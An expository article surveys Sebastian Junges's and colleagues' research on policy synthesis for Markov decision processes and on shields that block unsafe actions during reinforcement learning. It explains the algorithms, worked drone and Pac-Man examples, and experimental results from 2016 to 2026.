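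### Policies for many situations

In the robot example, the only choice is which parts to use. Often the robot also has to choose its actions, and the best actions depend on the situation. In *Policies Grow on Trees*, the paper that won a prize at ATVA, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a robot that brings coffee to a desk in a room with a slippery floor and one chair. The manufacturer wants it to succeed 99% of the time, wherever the chair is. The robot scans the room on entering, so it can use a different policy for each chair position, but storing a separate policy for every position would be wasteful.

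The algorithm treats the problem as a game. One player picks the robot's actions, and an opponent picks the room and may change it after every step. If the robot's player can still reach 99%, that player's policy works in every room. If not, the algorithm splits the set of rooms and tries again.

A small example in the paper has two models. When both players cooperate, the highest probability of success is 0.8, so a requirement of 0.9 is impossible in either model. When they play against each other, the robot's player can still guarantee 0.6, so a single policy is enough to meet a requirement of 0.5 in both models.

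The result is a tree of questions about the situation, with a policy at the end of each branch. In the coffee robot example, the robot goes along the left wall if the chair is on the right, and through the bottom right corner if the chair is at the upper left. If the chair is near the entrance, no policy reaches 99%. In the benchmark with 94 million models, each policy covers about 380,000 of them on average.

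Such a tree selects a policy, but each policy may still be a table with a row for every state, which nobody could read for the drone with a million states. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for policies that fit into a short decision tree, with questions such as "is the battery nearly empty?". It discards whole groups of policies at once, as PAYNT does, and uses a logical solver to test whether the remaining ones fit into a tree of a given depth. It was orders of magnitude faster than the best previous exact method. It can also shrink an existing tree. For an MDP with 1.5 million states, it made the tree 90% smaller and lost only 1% of the optimal performance.

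An engineer may want a simple policy that works in several possible worlds, whichever one is real. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, built a model checker into Z3, a widely used logical solver. Z3 fixes some of the choices in a policy, and the model checker calculates the best result that is still possible. If that result is not good enough, Z3 rules out every policy that makes those choices. The combination was orders of magnitude faster than encoding the entire problem as one logical formula, and it solved many benchmarks that earlier specialised methods could not.

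## Shields for reinforcement learning, 2016–2026

PAYNT and similar tools compute a policy from a model that covers everything relevant to the task. But engineers often know how a robot might crash without knowing which route is most efficient. The robot can find that route by reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, but some trials may be dangerous. A shield blocks or replaces dangerous actions, whereas a runtime monitor would only raise an alarm.

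### Learning within a safe set of actions

Junges worked on this problem in Aachen before the word "shield" was common in RL. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), a paper for TACAS 2016, describes a robot that has to cross a room while a janitor moves around at random. The robot has a model of the janitor, but it can learn how much fuel each kind of floor requires only by driving over it. Before the robot sets off, an algorithm selects the allowed actions for each state, so that every policy using only these actions keeps the probability of a collision below a limit. The robot then uses Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, to look for the one of these policies that uses the least fuel.

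Selecting the actions is difficult because actions that each belong to some safe policy can be unsafe in combination. In one example from the paper, there are two states with two actions each, and the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 30%. Three of the four combinations meet this limit, but the fourth reaches a bad state with probability 36%. The algorithm therefore has to forbid one of the two actions in that combination before anyone knows which performs better.

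The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so Junges and colleagues used a logical solver to find one safe set of actions at a time. The robot learns the best policy within that set, then the solver excludes this policy and finds another set. This repeats until a policy performs well enough or is provably optimal.

In the janitor example, the first set already contained the safe policy with the lowest cost. In the largest test, with an exploring robot and 1,495 states, the best policy after seven rounds still had a cost of 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9.

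### Classical shields: working backwards from the bad states

The conflicts disappear if the agent must never reach a bad state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, applied this stricter requirement to RL. Junges was not a co-author, but the later shields build on the one in this paper.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to compute such a shield backwards from the bad states:

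1. Mark all bad states as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked one.

The running time is linear in the size of the model. An agent that starts in an unmarked state always has at least one allowed action, and no allowed action can take it into danger. The shield never interferes with an agent that is already perfectly safe.

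The drone in the wind shows why this is often too strict. "Crashed" is the bad state. A drone that has drifted may crash at either speed, so "drifted" is dangerous too. A drone on course may crash if it flies fast and may drift if it flies slowly, so "on course" is also dangerous. The drone therefore has no safe state to start in. If it could also hover, the shield would allow only hovering.

### Probabilistic shields, 2018–2020

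Junges, Jansen, Könighofer, Bloem and Alex Serban developed a shield that accepts some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate the risk of an action as the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes this action now and the safest possible actions from then on. The shield compares this with the risk of the safest action in the same state. It allows an action if

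δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.7, an action may be at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as risky as the safest one. For the drone in light wind, this gives:

| State | Action | Risk | Compared with the safest action | Shield with δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
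| On course | Slow | 9.1% | 1 times | Allows |
| On course | Fast | 11.8% | 1.3 times | Allows |
| Drifted | Slow | 18.2% | 1 times | Allows |
| Drifted | Fast | 30% | 1.65 times | Blocks |

This shield is quick to apply because it needs only a table of risks, which a model checker can compute in advance. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues write in the CONCUR version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) that finding safe sets of actions, as in the 2016 paper, takes even more computation than model checking.

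Junges and his co-authors tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They first learned how the ghosts behave by observing them in small mazes. They left the dots out of their safety model because dots affect the score but not the danger. This reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². That was still far too many to analyse at once, so they used Storm to look only ten steps ahead from each position, with a separate calculation for each ghost.

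The other test was a warehouse where forklifts collect packages and can collide in narrow corridors. The success rates cover 300 training episodes:

| Task | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, 1 ghost | 4% | 84% |
| Pac-Man, 2 ghosts | 4% | 40% |
| Pac-Man, 3 ghosts | 1% | 7% |
| Pac-Man, 4 ghosts | 0% | 0% |
| Warehouse, shield at 8 crossings | 16% | 71% |

The mazes with more ghosts were also larger. With three or four ghosts, a ten-step lookahead was too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, but computing it took more than five hours on a single processor core.

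The shield limits how much worse each action may be than the best alternative, but not the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make an accident likely. In the table for the drone, the shield allows fast flight on course and only slow flight after drifting. A drone that follows this policy crashes with probability 12.1%, compared with 9.1% under the safest policy.

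### When the agent cannot see the state

The Pac-Man shield always has access to the ghosts' positions. Junges, Jansen and Topcu worked with Steven Carr of the University of Texas at Austin on shields for agents that receive only observations, as in a POMDP. Carr, Junges and colleagues return to absolute safety in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), which appeared at AAAI 2023.

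Their shield keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given its observations and actions so far. It allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, no matter which of these states it is in. For example, if there could be a gas leak, the shield stops a robot from turning on the light, however unlikely the leak is. The shield therefore works without probabilities. The guarantee that the agent avoids bad states holds as long as the model includes every transition that can happen in reality.

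Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated grid worlds. In these, an agent had to:

- collect valuable rocks and leave dangerous ones;
- cross a grid without running out of fuel;
- escape from a faster robot;
- avoid patrolling robots;
- intercept a robot before it left;
- find the exit of a maze with hidden traps.

They used five deep RL algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. For REINFORCE, they also examined what happened when they removed the shield after 1,000 training episodes. They either switched it off at once or applied it with a gradually falling probability. These are the average numbers of safety violations across the six worlds, with 5,000 episodes of training and at most one violation per episode:

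| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent can therefore learn much of the shield's behaviour, and without the shield its rewards stayed close to those of an agent that kept it. This is useful when a shield is stricter than necessary and an occasional violation does little harm, but the shield has to stay on where a single accident is unacceptable.

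The shield often made learning faster too. In the maze, an agent choosing actions at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after 47 steps on average, so it began to collect rewards much earlier. When Carr and colleagues gave agents the list of possible states but no shield, the agents learned somewhat faster but still made unsafe choices.

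In the escape task, the shield made little difference to the reward. The actions it blocked seldom led to a collision, so agents without a shield were rarely punished for them. A shielded agent that moved at random reached the exit in only 8% of episodes, because a shield keeps the agent out of danger but does not guide it towards its goal.

### The case for shields in 2025

Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen, Junges and Pranger point out in their *Communications of the ACM* article that RL by itself gives no safety guarantee during or after training. Developers can punish unsafe actions with negative rewards, but a fully trained agent may still choose one. A shield enforces safety separately, using a model and a precise statement of what must not happen, while the agent learns to perform well.

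The five authors distinguish two ways of connecting a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing system, but the learning algorithm may credit the agent's original action with a reward that the replacement earned. The authors recommend linking the reward to the action carried out.

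*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes two experiments with a simulated delivery drone. In the first, another drone tries to collide with it. With a classical shield, the agent never violated the safety requirement and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time. Without a shield, it eventually reached a similar reward, but only after collisions during training.

In the second experiment, the drone has to avoid buildings, and in each grid cell the wind pushes it off its path with probability 5%. The shield looks 20 steps ahead. It allows an action if the drone could still keep the probability of a crash within those steps below a fixed limit:

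| Shield | Route that the drone learned |
|---|---|
| None | The shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings |
| Limit of 5% or 3% | Between the buildings, but slightly further from them |
| Limit of 0 | All the way around the building |

Lower limits led to fewer violations. In this one grid world, drones with a limit of 3% or 5% learned faster and earned more reward than drones with no shield or a limit of zero.

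The main limitation the five authors admit is that a shield is only as good as its model. A shield can prevent the drone from entering a state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the camera recognises an obstacle. If the model wrongly labels a state harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. They also warn that a shield can slow learning by keeping the agent away from situations it could learn from. Shields can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger models. When the article was published, researchers had only recently begun to apply shields to robots and self-driving cars.

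The article ends with open questions, including how to obtain a reliable model, how to keep guarantees valid in a changing world, and how to give meaningful guarantees about probabilities. Junges makes no statement in the article or the other shield papers about AI takeover, a pause in AI development or regulation.

### Why a limit on each step can fail

Small risks add up, so a shield that checks each step separately can let the total risk exceed the limit. Suppose an action has a 6% risk of an accident, a risk-free alternative is always available, and the limit is 10%. The shield will allow the action every time, because the risk from that step onward is only 6% if the agent then switches to the alternative. After four uses, the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%.

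Könighofer and colleagues give a similar example, in which the risky action has a 10% risk of an accident at each of four steps. An agent that always takes it has an accident with probability 34%, although the limit for the whole run is 10%. A shield could prevent this by allowing the action only once. They still prefer to check each step separately. They argue that a shield that counts past risks is hard to compute and tends to be too cautious, because it restricts the agent for risks that have already passed without an accident.

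That is a reasonable choice if the aim is to help an agent learn with fewer accidents. But it does not guarantee that at most one run in ten will end badly, which is what a 10% limit seems to mean.

### Why no shield can have both properties

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, with Junges as last author, ask whether any shield can keep this promise. They want a shield with two properties:

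- **Safety:** whatever the agent tries to do, the total probability of reaching a bad state stays within the limit.
- **Maximal permissiveness:** the shield never interferes with an agent whose policy is already within the limit.

A classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model for which no shield has both.

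Their example limits the risk of reaching a bad state to 50%. Chance sends the agent to one of two places, pictured here as a left room and a right room, each with probability 50%. In either room, the agent can choose a safe action or one that is certain to lead to the bad state. An agent that would take the bad action in only one room, whether left or right, has a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit. An agent that would take it in both rooms has a risk of 100%.

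Now suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the bad action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would have behaved safely in the right room and was therefore within the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the bad action in the right room to remain safe, and it then interferes with an agent that takes the bad action only there.

In the 2016 example, a shield with memory could have avoided the conflict by tracking which safe policy the agent was following. Memory does not help here because no run passes through both rooms, so the shield has no record of what the agent would have done in the other one.

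### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield has to make an assumption about how the agent would have acted on the paths it did not take. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. It adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken on the current path, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and intervenes once the total exceeds the allowance. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths, and permits risky actions only once the agent has acted safely enough to offset that assumed risk.

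Heck and colleagues also define saturated shields. These are safe, and they allow so much that permitting any further policy would make them unsafe. In the example with two rooms, the shields behave as follows:

| Shield | Bad action in the left room | Bad action in the right room | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allows | Allows | 100% |
| Pessimistic | Blocks | Blocks | 0% |
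| Saturated, one version | Allows | Blocks | 50% |
| Saturated, another version | Blocks | Allows | 50% |

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent but can exceed the risk limit, while the pessimistic shield is always safe but blocks far more than necessary. Saturated shields use all of the permitted risk, but someone has to decide where to allow it.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they work towards one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through choices that the agent has made or tried to make. For each choice, they calculate the worst risk that the shield would permit if it also allowed that choice, and they add it only if the risk stays within the limit.

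They can do this in advance from a log file ("offline") or while the agent is running ("online"). The online version blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would be unsafe. In the example, it could allow the bad action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 100%.

### What the new shields achieve and cost

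Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power management system and two drone delivery tasks. They compared them with a classical shield and with a step-by-step shield that limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest possible risk. These are the results for the two drone tasks with a limit of 20% and an agent trained without regard for safety:

| Shield | Smaller task: risk | Smaller task: actions allowed | Larger task: risk | Larger task: actions allowed |
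|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | All | 91% | All |
| Classical | 0% | 21% | 0% | 16% |
| Step by step | 24% | All | 14% | 92% |
| Online | 16% | 54% | 20% | 73% |
| Offline | 20% | 66% | 20% | 74% |

In the smaller task, the step-by-step shield blocked nothing and the drone exceeded the limit. In the larger one, it happened to stay within the limit and allowed more than the new shields did, but it does not guarantee staying within the limit, whereas the online and offline shields do. In most tests, the new shields allowed more than any other shield that met the limit.

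The pessimistic shield was as restrictive as the classical one in practice, and the optimistic shield was no better than the step-by-step shield. The original 2018 shield also blocked every risky action in these models, because it allows only actions whose risk is within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible risk, and each model has a policy with zero risk.

The guarantees require additional time, memory and data. On the smaller drone task, the online shield handled about 700 decisions per second and used over 400 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical shield handled 2,700 and used about two megabytes. Most of the offline shields needed around 40,000 construction steps to come close to their final permissiveness. Shields that ignore the agent's history can be much smaller. They worked well for power management, but in the larger drone task they were no more permissive than the classical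 shield.

All of these shields also require complete knowledge of the MDP. Heck and colleagues plan to extend them to cases where only the part relevant to safety is known, as in the Pac-Man model without the dots.
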